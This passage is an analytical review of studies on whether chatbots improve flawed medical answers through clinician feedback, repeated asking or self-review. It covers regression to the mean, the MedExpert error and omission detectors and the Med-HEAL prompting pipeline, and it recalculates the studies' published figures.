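The individual scores make the improvement look less substantial. Each answer got the grade that most of the three doctors gave it, or poor if all three disagreed. Six of the 13 poor answers were rated poor only because the doctors had given one grade of each kind. Five of those six improved, compared with three of the seven that a majority had called poor. After a three-way split, one doctor changing a grade by one step can raise the rating, even if the answer hasn't got better. For example, the summed score of a ChatGPT-4 answer about spectacles and contact lenses fell from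 6 to 5 after revision, but its rating rose from poor to borderline because two doctors now agreed.

The researchers replied "That does not seem quite right" only to flawed answers, so the chatbots also learned that they had made a mistake. Self-review doesn't normally include this help. The researchers didn't send the reply to the other 80 answers, 61 of which had good ratings. A chatbot that gives in whenever a user doubts it would have made some of these worse, and the study could not have detected that.

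The second study, *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023), had 33 physicians write 180 questions in their own specialties and score ChatGPT's answers from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct). Thirty-six answers scored 2 or lower. The researchers asked 34 of those questions again in new conversations 8 to 17 days later, without mentioning the first answer or asking for a correction. Of the new answers, 26 scored higher, 7 the same and 1 lower, and the mean score rose from 1.6 to 3.9.

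One question asked how long a patient with a stroke from a narrowed brain artery should take two anti-clotting drugs together. The first answer was at least a year, and it scored 1. Eleven days later, the answer was 90 days, with longer treatment for some patients, and it scored 6. If a neurologist had criticised the first answer in between, people would have credited the criticism for the higher score.

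### Regression to the mean

Goodman and colleagues suggest that updates to ChatGPT and feedback from its users could explain the improvement. Those may have helped, but regression to the mean probably accounts for much of it. An extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because luck helped to make the first one extreme. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next, and a grader's judgement varies too. Selecting the lowest scores therefore selects for bad luck as well as lack of knowledge, and only the lack of knowledge carries over to the second attempt. The mean for all 180 first answers was 4.4, so a rise from 1.6 to 3.9 brought the worst answers most of the way to the chatbot's usual standard.

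In an extreme case, a model can appear to fix most of its errors without correcting anything. Suppose it has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently every time it is asked. It gets about 20 wrong on the first pass. If researchers ask those 20 again, about 16 come out right, an apparent repair rate of 80%. If they also ask the other 80 again, about 16 come out wrong, so accuracy is still about 80%. Researchers who repeat only the questions the model got wrong would count the 16 gains and miss the losses.

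A real chatbot is steadier than this, and *Assessment of ChatGPT’s Compliance with ESC-Acute Coronary Syndrome Management Guidelines* (Geneş and Çelik, 2024) indicates by how much. Geneş and Çelik asked GPT-4 the same 50 multiple-choice questions about treating heart attacks and related conditions twice, 30 days apart, with no feedback in between.

| | Right after 30 days | Wrong after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
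| Right at first | 36 | 4 |
| Wrong at first | 6 | 4 |

Six of the ten wrong answers became right, which is the same 60% that ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard achieved in the myopia study. Four of the 40 right answers became wrong, and overall accuracy rose only from 80% to 84%, well within chance. On 50 true-or-false questions the answers moved less: two of eight wrong ones became right and one of 42 right ones became wrong. (The paper reports a kappa of 0.93 for the multiple-choice questions and takes it as a sign of high consistency, but the counts above give about 0.32.)

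Ten wrong answers are far too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the design is the relevant one here. A study of expert feedback needs a control group of flawed answers for which the model just gets the question again. If feedback corrects 60% of flawed answers and asking again corrects 50%, the feedback adds only ten percentage points. The study also has to run both procedures on right answers to measure how often each makes them wrong. And if the feedback comes with an instruction to review, some answers should get that instruction alone. A study that adds past mistakes to a review prompt, as Med-HEAL does, needs to compare it with the same prompt without the mistakes.

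Another control for procedures that call the model many times, noted by Huang and colleagues, is to have the model answer afresh each time and take the most common answer. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer and 88.2% with a vote over nine. When copies of the model criticised one another's solutions, using nine responses in all, the score was 83.0%. Ten rounds of self-review should have to beat a vote using similar compute, and Zhan and colleagues don't report one.

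The problem of selective retesting persisted in at least one feedback study after 2023. *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models* tested OpenAI's o1 and two older models on questions about myeloma, and specialists gave feedback only on answers they had judged insufficient.

### How far this carries over to newer models

The small gain on MedQA doesn't seem to carry over reliably, even to closely related models. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five neutral follow-up requests to reconsider on the same 1,273 questions. When asked to reread the question and verify its reasoning, GPT-4.1 fell from 92.5% to 92.1%, a loss of about five questions, whereas GPT-4o had gained 13. Claude Sonnet 4, with its extended reasoning switched off, fell from 91.2% to 81.5%, or about 123 questions. It fell to 69.6% when asked to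 identify and remove any assumptions that went beyond the question, but scored 91.3% when asked to take a brief moment to review.

Manczak and colleagues conclude that follow-up turns do not by themselves harm accuracy, which fits four of their five models but hardly fits Claude. Claude's accuracy fell oddly far for such mild requests. Some of the drop might come from replies that didn't end with a letter in the required format, but exam questions also often depend on unstated assumptions, and a model that discards them could easily go wrong. Either way, the wording of the review prompt affects accuracy, as it did in Zhang's experiment on BoolQ, so the baseline that expert feedback has to beat depends on which prompt is used.

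The closest evidence on models that reason at length before answering comes from outside medicine. Stav and colleagues found that self-review raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by one point on 161 expert-level questions, correcting 17 answers and making 15 others wrong. They suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning, leaving less to fix in a separate review. On a hard reasoning test, self-review again helped more on subtasks whose answers two other models rated as easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). Some medical answers, such as dose calculations, are easy to check, but judging which treatment comes first depends mostly on knowing the guideline.

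Language models also now make few errors on licensing exams, which leaves little for review to correct. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four reasoning models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, got only about 22 wrong, so changing even a few correct answers to wrong ones could cancel the gains from review.

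Models make more errors when they have no answer options to choose from. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the options from diagnostic cases based on MedQA, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 75.0%. This leaves far more errors for a correction procedure to fix, but we can't infer from the results of multiple-choice review how many it would fix.

Newer models' answers vary less between attempts, but they still vary. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 patients' questions about breathing problems twice, several days apart. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Physicians judged 18 of ChatGPT-5.5's first-round answers unacceptable, and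 its two answers were inconsistent for nine questions. If each inconsistency means that one answer was acceptable and the other wasn't, and if these changes went equally often in both directions, then asking again would have corrected four or five of the 18, or about 25%. The same estimate for the other two chatbots is nearly 30%.

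## MedExpert: clinicians mark the errors in chatbot answers

Clinicians' comments on other answers might tell a model what they would object to in its own, if the comments are specific and reliable enough. An instruction to check its answer doesn't give the model this information. *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) collected clinicians' comments on 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Other studies have since used these comments to test whether models find the same faults.

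### What the clinicians marked

Practising clinicians in the two specialties wrote 108 questions, and five models answered each one. The models ranged from Llama-2 Chat 7B, a small general model from 2023, to OpenBioLLM-70B, a larger one with extra training on biomedical text. When clinicians found a wrong statement, they highlighted it, labelled it false, rated its severity and wrote a reason. They also recorded omissions and rated each one's potential harm as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening.

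One answer described dizziness upon standing, "also known as orthostatic hypotension", as relatively common during pregnancy. The clinician objected that orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis and not just dizziness on standing. (It is a measured fall in blood pressure, and some people who have it feel nothing.) The clinician explained the error but didn't write a corrected sentence. The fix is easy here because the answer only has to say that such dizziness can be a symptom of orthostatic hypotension.

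The clinicians marked 224 of 10,174 sentences (2.2%) as wrong. Omissions affected far more of the text. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission rated moderate or worse, and 34% of the answers had one.

### How far other clinicians agreed

Most answers in MedExpert were marked by only one clinician. Agreement was low where several clinicians marked the same answer, so Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, had five clinicians recheck every sentence marked as wrong. They list 225 such sentences for the recheck, one more than they count in the full dataset.

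| Verdict after the recheck | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with the original comment and severity unchanged | 40 |
| Wrong, but with a different comment or severity | 46 |
| Not wrong, but something is missing | 37 |
| A general comment and not an error | 39 |
| No error | 63 |

Only 86 of the 225 sentences (38%) still counted as wrong after the recheck. Few-shot prompting would take its examples from marks like these. If someone picked four of the original criticisms at random, the chance that the recheck had confirmed all four would be about 2%.

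The recheck may have been too lenient. The clinicians saw six models' judgments and reasoning for each sentence, and these models miss most of the errors that clinicians mark. A clinician who was unsure about a sentence could easily have deferred to several models that found no error in it.

MedExpert's clinicians also seem to have missed errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) used GPT-5 to look for errors in the same answers, then showed medical experts 124 passages on which GPT-5 and MedExpert disagreed. The experts judged that 78% of the passages flagged only by GPT-5 contained an error. One answer told a woman considering amniocentesis, a test that draws fluid from the womb with a needle, that mild bleeding afterwards is normal. The expert judged this a major error, and the answer's description of her lying with her feet in stirrups a minor one.

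The 78% is not an estimate of what MedExpert should have marked, because Cecil and Freedman used a broader definition of error and their experts read GPT-5's objection before giving a final verdict. The experts' verdicts are not very reliable either. On a separate set of answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, two medical experts judging the same disputed passage agreed 81% of the time. But they called nearly every passage an error, so their agreement was barely better than chance (a chance-corrected score of 0.05).

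### Checking an answer claim by claim

The code in *MedExpert*, a repository from JHU-CLSP, the Johns Hopkins group behind the dataset, runs two detectors for wrong statements and two for omissions. Both detectors for wrong statements use the method introduced in *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025), in which a model splits each sentence into separately checkable claims and judges each one true or false. One detector uses GPT-4o without retrieved sources, while the other gives the judging model passages from medical papers, textbooks and reference works.

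Medical advice is hard to split into separate claims because it is full of conditions. An older method extracted the claim "The tests are rare" from a sentence about what doctors may recommend if certain tests are rare. MedScore's prompt includes eight worked examples that show how to keep such conditions. The judging step can also go wrong. In one example, a chatbot wrote that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off physically demanding work after the removal of a wrist cyst. The judging model labeled this false only because the retrieved passages gave no general recommendation.

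Huang, Dai and colleagues tested the retrieval method with newer models and allowed the models to answer that the evidence was missing or mixed. They counted a sentence as flagged only if the evidence contradicted one of its claims. With the best retrieval program they tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 17.0% of the 224 sentences that clinicians had marked as wrong. The same setup caught 81.4% of the false claims in SciFact, a test whose claims come from research abstracts.

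GPT-5.4 did somewhat better on the rechecked sentences. It flagged 22 of the 86 that clinicians had confirmed as wrong (25.6%) and 17 of the 139 that they had cleared (12.2%). So it could partly tell the two groups apart, but it missed about three quarters of the confirmed errors.

Over the whole dataset, the published scores imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 680 sentences, of which clinicians had marked only 38 as errors. Some of the other 640 are probably real errors that the clinicians missed. Even so, a program that rewrote every flagged sentence would change many that were right and leave most of the marked errors in place. Flagging every sentence with a claim that the evidence didn't clearly support would catch 45.1% of the marked errors, but it would flag about a third of all sentences.

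GPT-5.4 wrote about eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but found the same share of the confirmed errors. Replacing the fixed library with a Google search lowered the share from 25.6% to 17.4%, though with so few errors this could be chance. The search misled GPT-5.4 on the claim about dizziness. Google returned a hospital's page that used "orthostatic hypotension" as a synonym for feeling dizzy on standing, and GPT-5.4 accepted the claim. It correctly rejected the claim when the library supplied a definition of the term as a fall in blood pressure.

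These tests required GPT-5.4 to judge from the retrieved passages alone, so they don't measure how many errors it would catch using its own knowledge. GPT-5 did much better in Cecil and Freedman's study, where it had a simple instruction to find factual errors. On the answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, it found 71% of the errors on a reference list that medical experts helped settle. Individual first-round annotators, who included medical professionals, students and AI researchers, found 21%.

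The comparison favors GPT-5 because the experts reviewed the passages it had flagged, so the reference list could include errors that only GPT-5 noticed but not errors that nobody noticed. New runs whose findings the experts had not reviewed scored lower, but they still found far more errors than an individual annotator did. The MedExpert scores probably understate how well models find wrong statements.

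### Looking for what is missing

Claim-by-claim checking cannot find an omission, because there is no claim to check. The repository's two omission detectors take different approaches. One asks a model what is missing without showing it any examples, and the other, called HealthBench-ICL, adds examples from HealthBench. (ICL stands for in-context learning, another name for learning from examples in the prompt.)

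DeLucia and colleagues tested both approaches on a later version of MedExpert. In their version with HealthBench examples, a program finds the two HealthBench questions most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt with their physician-written criteria. The model then writes a checklist for the new question and checks the answer against it. The examples are matched to the question, but they describe what a good answer should contain and don't include criticism of a flawed one.

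Another of their prompts comes closer to giving a model expert feedback on other answers. It shows the model several answers with clinician-based grades and explanations, then has it grade the completeness of a new answer. In one example, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has itching all over her hands and feet. The answer recommends moisturiser and warm baths, and seeing a clinician only if the symptoms are severe. According to the explanation, the answer omits cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver condition that can cause stillbirth, and the woman should go to the hospital for fetal testing.

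The table gives the results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The approximate figures for complete answers are derived from the published scores. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

| Prompt | Incomplete answers flagged | Complete answers flagged | AUC |
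|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale, no examples | 52% | 42% | 0.55 |
| Three-point scale, three examples | 82% | 69% | 0.56 |
| Five-point scale, no examples | 93% | 89% | 0.56 |
| Five-point scale, ten examples | 97% | 97% | 0.55 |
| Checklist based on two HealthBench questions | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

On the three-point scale, the examples led GPT-5 Mini to flag many more of the incomplete answers, but also many more of the complete ones. With the HealthBench examples, it flagged nearly every answer. Without examples, Llama 3.3-70B flagged none of the incomplete answers on the three-point scale. With examples, it flagged 51% of them and about 38% of the complete ones.

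DeLucia and colleagues conclude that examples change how readily a model objects, but not how well it separates complete answers from incomplete ones. The MedExpert results largely support this, since no AUC rose above 0.56. The HealthBench results are less uniform, as examples with the three-point scale raised Llama's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58. The model GPT-4.1 assigned the HealthBench labels by applying physicians' criteria.

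The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. The prompts that contained them also told the model to search for missing information and reason through four steps, and no prompt gave these instructions without the examples. The instructions alone might have produced much of the extra suspicion.

### Why omissions are harder to find

A wrong statement identifies the subject to check. Anyone who checks the sentence about dizziness will look up orthostatic hypotension, and the definition shows the error. When an answer leaves something out, nothing in the text points to the missing subject, and the model also has to decide which of many possible additions a patient needs.

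Models' reasons seem to match clinicians' more often for wrong statements than for omissions. When Huang, Dai and colleagues flagged every sentence that the evidence didn't fully support, they caught 48 of the 86 confirmed errors, and the model's reason matched the clinician's in 38 of those 48. DeLucia and colleagues compared reasons for omissions, using pooled data from MedExpert and HealthBench. When a model and the clinical reference both judged an answer incomplete, the model identified all or nearly all of the clinicians' concerns in 24.6% of cases, some in 45.2% and none in 30.2%. The gap is only a rough indication because people compared the reasons for wrong statements, while GPT-5 Mini compared those for omissions.

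In one of these cases, a pregnant woman asked for advice about weightlifting. The clinician thought the answer should have told her to avoid weights that could drop on her abdomen. The model also called the answer incomplete, but because it lacked warnings about pre-eclampsia and painful contractions. DeLucia and colleagues point out that a program rewriting the answer based on the model's feedback would address the wrong omission. The revised answer would be longer and look more careful, but it still wouldn't tell her to avoid those weights.

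Models also have to judge how much an omission matters. On the three-point scale without examples, models missed the omission entirely in 77.0% of the incomplete answers they passed as complete. With examples, this share fell to 49.9%, but the share in which they identified the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points. The examples seem to have helped models detect omissions more than judge their severity.

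A separate dataset of mental-health conversations also suggests that omissions are harder to detect. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.717 for false or invented content and 0.637 for omissions. F1 combines the share of real faults a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is usually lower for rarer faults, but omissions were more common in this dataset (3.7% of samples against 2.0%), so rarity doesn't explain their lower score.

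### From finding faults to rewriting answers

All of these experiments measure detection. None of the follow-up studies has a model rewrite an answer after reading a few of the clinicians' comments, and JHU-CLSP's code has no rewriting step, so they provide no repair or damage rates for few-shot correction. Poor detection is a bad sign for a method that must first find the error, but it doesn't rule out repair, since models sometimes fix answers whose errors they haven't recognised.

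MedExpert's comments would suit a direct test, with some precautions. The examples should come from the 86 confirmed errors, or from omissions that a second clinician has checked. Because five models answered each question, all five answers to a question should be used either as examples or as answers to correct. Otherwise, a comment on one model's answer about itching could reveal what another model's answer to the same question missed. MedExpert has no reference answers, so clinicians would have to write some or mark the rewritten answers without knowing which prompt produced each one.

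The test would also have to include the sentences and answers that were already sound. If rewriting repaired 40% of the 224 sentences marked as wrong, or about 90, it would introduce as many errors as it removed if it also spoiled just 0.9% of the other 9,950 sentences, which is one sentence in every six answers. Omissions leave more room for improvement. If rewriting completed 40% of the incomplete answers, the number of complete answers would rise unless it removed something important from more than about 21% of the already complete ones. But filling a gap usually means adding sentences, and each of those can be wrong.

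## Med-HEAL: past mistakes and their corrections as examples

Med-HEAL, the study by Liao and colleagues whose GPT-4o judge was mentioned earlier, also tested whether five small models answered more questions correctly when their prompts included past mistakes and their corrections. Adding one past mistake with its correction slightly lowered the accuracy of all five. A longer procedure, in which each model first reviewed its own answer, raised accuracy in four of the five. But the example in that procedure seems to have been a good answer rather than a mistake, so the gain is weak evidence that models learn from mistakes.

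### Questions about hospital records

The 962 questions come from *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a test built on discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. GPT-4 drafted 1,000 questions and answers, each about a different patient. Three clinicians then removed 38 questions, reworded 206 and changed 338 of the remaining answers. A typical question asks how doctors treated an infection, or how a patient's medication changed between two hospital stays. Each patient had one to three summaries, totalling up to 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

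Most of the information the model needs is therefore in the record, and its task is to find the right passage and report it accurately. This limits what an example can teach, because knowing one patient's fracture or drug dose doesn't help the model answer questions about another patient. An example can still show how to read a record carefully and how much detail the judge requires.

### How 348 wrong answers became examples

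BioMistral answered all 962 questions in free text. GPT-4o accepted 614 answers and rejected 348, which became the store of mistakes. GPT-4o also sorted the rejected answers by type, finding factual errors in 341, incomplete reasoning in 286 and invented sources in 18, with many answers in more than one group. One question asked whether a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had improved between two dates. BioMistral gave both values correctly, 9.0 and then 11.6, but answered that the level had not improved.

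Only part of this counts as expert feedback. Medical students checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers and noted the kinds of error they found, but Liao and colleagues say their experiments mainly used the right-or-wrong labels and the answers. The corrections are presumably the test's reference answers, which clinicians had reviewed. The prompt for learning from a mistake contains a wrong answer and a right one, with no comment on what was wrong. A model reading the haemoglobin example would have to work out for itself that the error was in the conclusion and not in the two numbers.

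Some of the labels are probably wrong too. If GPT-4o made errors at the rates found in the students' check, about 27 of the 348 answers labeled as mistakes were right, and about 58 of the 614 accepted answers were wrong. A prompt could then present a right answer as a mistake to avoid, and if it contained only that example, no other example would offset it.

BioMistral's starting accuracy is also inconsistent. It was 63.8% when Liao and colleagues built the store, but 53.8% when they compared prompts on the same 962 questions. This 10-point difference is larger than any gain the study reports. The model may have received different instructions the second time, or GPT-4o may have judged more strictly.

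### Comparing the prompts

For the prompts with examples, a program converted each patient's discharge note into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the earlier case with the most similar note. Liao and colleagues compared seven conditions:

- **No example.** The prompt tells the model that it is a medical expert and asks the question.
- **Good answer.** The prompt adds an earlier question with an answer that GPT-4o had accepted.
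- **Mistake plus correction.** The prompt adds a rejected answer and the correct one, and tells the model to rely only on what the record states.
- **Both.** The prompt contains a mistake with its correction, followed by a good answer.
- **Evidence first.** The model extracts the relevant evidence before answering, with no example.
- **Answer first.** The model answers and then explains its reasoning, again with no example.
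- **Full pipeline.** The model reviews its first answer and rewrites it if it finds an error.

The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o accepted, before any adjustment for its errors. The models, with seven or eight billion weights each, are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. "DeepSeek" here is an 8-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek's much larger R1.

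| Prompt | BioMistral | DeepSeek | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 53.8 | 76.9 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 92.4 |
| Good answer | 52.2 | 74.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistake plus correction | 49.7 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Both | 48.4 | 74.7 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 93.0 |
| Evidence first | 52.9 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 93.7 |
| Answer first | 52.7 | 78.3 | 89.1 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
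| Full pipeline | 50.8 | 81.9 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 93.4 |

Of these, "mistake plus correction" is the closest to giving a model expert feedback on other answers. Every model did worse with it than with no example, by between 0.1 points (Llama) and 4.1 points (BioMistral). Most of these losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Showing a good answer worked at least as well as showing a mistake for every model except DeepSeek.

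These prompts test whether an example of a past mistake prevents errors, which is slightly different from testing correction. The model is given an earlier mistake and then answers a new question for the first time. It is never shown a flawed answer of its own. Huang and colleagues argued that any information offered for revision should also be tested this way. An example that doesn't prevent an error could still help a model recognise one in a finished answer, but Liao and colleagues don't report a condition that tests this.

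### Why the mistakes may not have helped

Mistakes have worked as examples elsewhere. The most direct comparison is the mathematics study that found models could do without explanations, *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) showed seven models eight wrong answers beside right ones, then asked them to correct new wrong answers. Accuracy was on average 4.4 points higher than with right answers alone, and 2.2 points higher than with explanations added. The mistakes also made models better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But every answer in the correction task was wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure how often models would change right answers to wrong ones.

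Several differences might explain the contrast. Alazraki and colleagues used eight examples to Med-HEAL's one, and most of their models were much larger. Their examples also contained everything needed to identify the error. If a wrong solution divides by the number of bags instead of multiplying, the mistake is clear from the problem itself. Med-HEAL's prompts, as quoted, include the earlier question and answers but not the record behind them. If the wrong answer attributes a fracture to a fall and the right one attributes it to a drug, a model without the record can detect the difference but can't identify what the first answer missed.

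The matching may also be a problem. Two patients with similar notes can prompt different questions, and a model can misread their records in different ways. In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) instead matched examples by error, using questions about images. They first recorded a model's mistakes on a large set of labelled images. For each new image, the model gave a provisional answer, and a program looked for past cases in which the model had wrongly given a similar answer. For example, if the model said that a building was brick, the prompt could include a concrete building it had earlier mistaken for brick.

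The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that takes images and text, show that the choice of mistakes matters. On questions that required outside knowledge, it scored 43.2% when the prompt contained only visually similar examples. Adding random past mistakes gave 42.9%, while adding mistakes matched to the provisional answer gave 47.8%. The last two prompts had the same number of examples, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. On bird identification, adding matched mistakes raised the score by only 1.4 points over visually similar examples alone.

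Med-HEAL could use the same idea. A model that misread the direction of a change in haemoglobin might learn more from an example of another misread trend than from one about a patient with the same illness. Matching by mistake would require a provisional answer, which the full pipeline has. But image labels are short, and a paragraph about a hospital stay would be harder to match by the mistake it might contain.

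Small models may also become less accurate whenever a prompt contains an example. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in worked examples while keeping every example correct. Accuracy still fell substantially in some tests of sentiment, logic and mathematics, especially with smaller models and harder tasks. This is consistent with DeepSeek's loss of 2.1 points when its prompt included a good answer, though Med-HEAL's examples were retrieved cases, not altered ones.

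### Learning from another model's mistakes

BioMistral made all the mistakes in the store, so the other four models received examples of errors they might never make, such as getting two haemoglobin values right and then drawing the opposite conclusion from the one they support. Liao and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose collecting errors from several models.

Using another model's mistakes as examples probably isn't the main reason the examples failed. BioMistral was the only model shown its own mistakes, and its performance fell the most. Alazraki and colleagues also took their wrong answers from older, weaker models, and those answers helped larger models. Zhao and Yu tested this directly by swapping the stores of mistakes among five image models. Using another model's mistakes instead of the model's own lowered scores by 0.7 points on average on questions requiring outside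 knowledge, and made almost no difference on bird identification.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who collects clinicians' comments on one chatbot and wants to use them with its successor. But the models that Zhao and Yu swapped were fairly close in ability. The typical errors of BioMistral and Qwen3 may have less in common, because BioMistral got nearly half the questions wrong in the comparison of prompts, while Qwen3 got fewer than one in ten wrong.

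### The full pipeline

The full pipeline is the only condition in which a model corrects an existing answer. It has five steps:

1. The model answers the question with no example.
2. The same model reviews its answer for errors in clinical reasoning. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. If it does find an error, the program retrieves an earlier case with a similar discharge note.
4. The model writes a new answer in two or three sentences. The prompt describes the error from step 2 and includes the retrieved case.
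5. A final check keeps the old answer if the new one looks worse.

Liao and colleagues describe the retrieved case in two ways. Their abstract and discussion refer to support from both mistakes and correct answers, but their table of prompts specifies "a retrieved correct example" and quotes wording that introduces "an example of a good answer". The appendix labels the results in general terms that fit either description. The quoted wording is the best evidence of what the models received, and it contains no past mistake. If the models did receive that wording, the condition with the best results doesn't test learning from past mistakes.

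It is also unclear how much the final check affected the scores. Liao and colleagues' summary of the pipeline in their discussion ends with the new answer, and a note to the appendix says only that answers without a detected error stay as they were. If they used the check for those scores, it must have made mistakes, because BioMistral's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.8%, which could not happen if the check always recognised the better answer.

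### Results for the five models

The paper's main results are adjusted for GPT-4o's errors, and they are inconsistent with the raw scores in its appendix. The table compares them. The fourth column applies the paper's adjustment formula to the raw score after correction. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the pipeline had no effect.

| Model | Raw score | Published adjusted score | Adjusted score after correction, recalculated | p-value |
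|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 76.9 → 81.9 | 76.9 → 85.9 | 83.1 | below 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1 | 89.1 → 90.1 | 92.1 → 94.1 | 93.4 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.7 → 92.6 | 91.6 → 92.8 | 96.5 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 | 92.4 → 93.4 | 96.3 → 98.0 | 97.5 | 0.07 |
| BioMistral | 53.8 → 50.8 | 48.1 → 50.4 | 44.3 | 0.11 |

DeepSeek improved by either measure, but the other results are less certain. Qwen2.5 gained 3.9 points in the raw scores but only 1.2 after an adjustment that should have enlarged the gain. BioMistral lost three points in one set of results and gained 2.3 in the other. The adjusted table's heading refers to the "best" performance, so its figures may come from another version of the pipeline. If Liao and colleagues chose the best of several versions using the same questions, that choice would inflate the gains.

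Three of the five improvements are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But running five tests raises the chance of a false positive, and after a standard correction for this, only DeepSeek's improvement remains significant.

The results tables don't show how many answers the pipeline repaired or damaged, but the published figures are enough to work out the counts for Llama. The significance test, McNemar's, uses only the questions on which GPT-4o's verdict changed. Across 962 questions, only the combination of 27 repairs and 12 new errors would produce both the adjusted gain of two points and the p-value of 0.024. The pipeline would then have repaired 26% of the answers first judged wrong (27 of 105) and damaged 1.4% of those first judged right (12 of 857). The same method gives about 28 repairs and 15 new errors for Qwen3. These counts assume that the published gain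 and p-value describe the same run, which is not certain given the discrepancies above.

If the reconstruction is right, the pipeline spoiled roughly one correct answer for every two wrong ones it fixed, and the net result was still a gain because it left nearly all the correct answers unchanged. Some of the fixes may be only rewording, though. Going by the error rates in the students' check, about 40 of the 105 Llama answers that GPT-4o initially rejected were actually correct.

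### What produced the gain

Liao and colleagues conclude that self-review improves answers and that examples aimed at the predicted error improve them further. Their results don't establish the second claim, because they report no condition with self-review but no example. The program also chose examples by the similarity of the discharge notes, not by the predicted error.

In the other conditions, a good answer on its own changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +0.7 points, so it is unlikely to account for DeepSeek's five-point gain. It might still help when the model also has a description of its error. Most of the gain more plausibly comes from one or more of the other parts of the pipeline. The new answer has to be short and rely strictly on the record, which gives the model less room to add something false. The model also gets a second attempt at the answers it flags as doubtful, and the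 final check may discard the worst revisions.

Liao and colleagues suggest that self-review helps most when a model can recognise its errors but still makes a fair number of them. The results for DeepSeek and BioMistral, one a success and the other a failure, fit this explanation. The results for Llama and Qwen2.5 are harder to explain. The two models started within half a point of each other, but Qwen2.5 gained almost four times as much in the raw scores, while Llama gained more in the adjusted scores. Testing the explanation would require counting how many right and wrong answers each model flagged.

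In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) made such a count for 100 hard mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once, and different models reviewed the same solutions. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and revised its work once.

| Reviewer | Solutions rejected | Repaired | Damaged | Final accuracy |
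|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 59 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model | 28 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini found 85% of its own errors, far more than gpt-oss-20b did, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 correct solutions. Self-review did little damage here, mainly because Gemini gave the same answer again in 15 of those 18 cases. In the other three, it changed its answer to a wrong one.

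Med-HEAL's rewriting prompt may make incorrect feedback harder for the model to ignore. It presents "a previous answer had this error" as fact and calls for a corrected answer. The prompt as quoted doesn't include the previous answer, so the model can't simply repeat it. Wrongly flagging a correct answer could therefore do more harm than in Tanveer's experiment, which would make the final check more important.

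The pipeline also takes longer. On a desktop computer, Llama took about 5 seconds to produce a first answer and 16 to complete the whole procedure, while Qwen2.5 took 5 and 17. Either model could have generated three new answers in that time for a majority vote, but neither Liao and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues report such a comparison.

The missing comparisons wouldn't require new expert work. The same flagged answers could go through the rewriting step with no example, with a good answer, and with a mistake and its correction, each time with and without the final check. If showing a mistake and its correction led to better rewrites than the other two options, that would be direct evidence that past mistakes help with correction.

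### Why BioMistral could not review itself

When asked for criticism, BioMistral often produced unrelated biomedical text, and Liao and colleagues conclude that it couldn't carry out the review. They point to its limit of about 4,000 tokens, which leaves little room for instructions once a long hospital record is in the prompt, and to its medical training, which may have weakened its ability to follow instructions.

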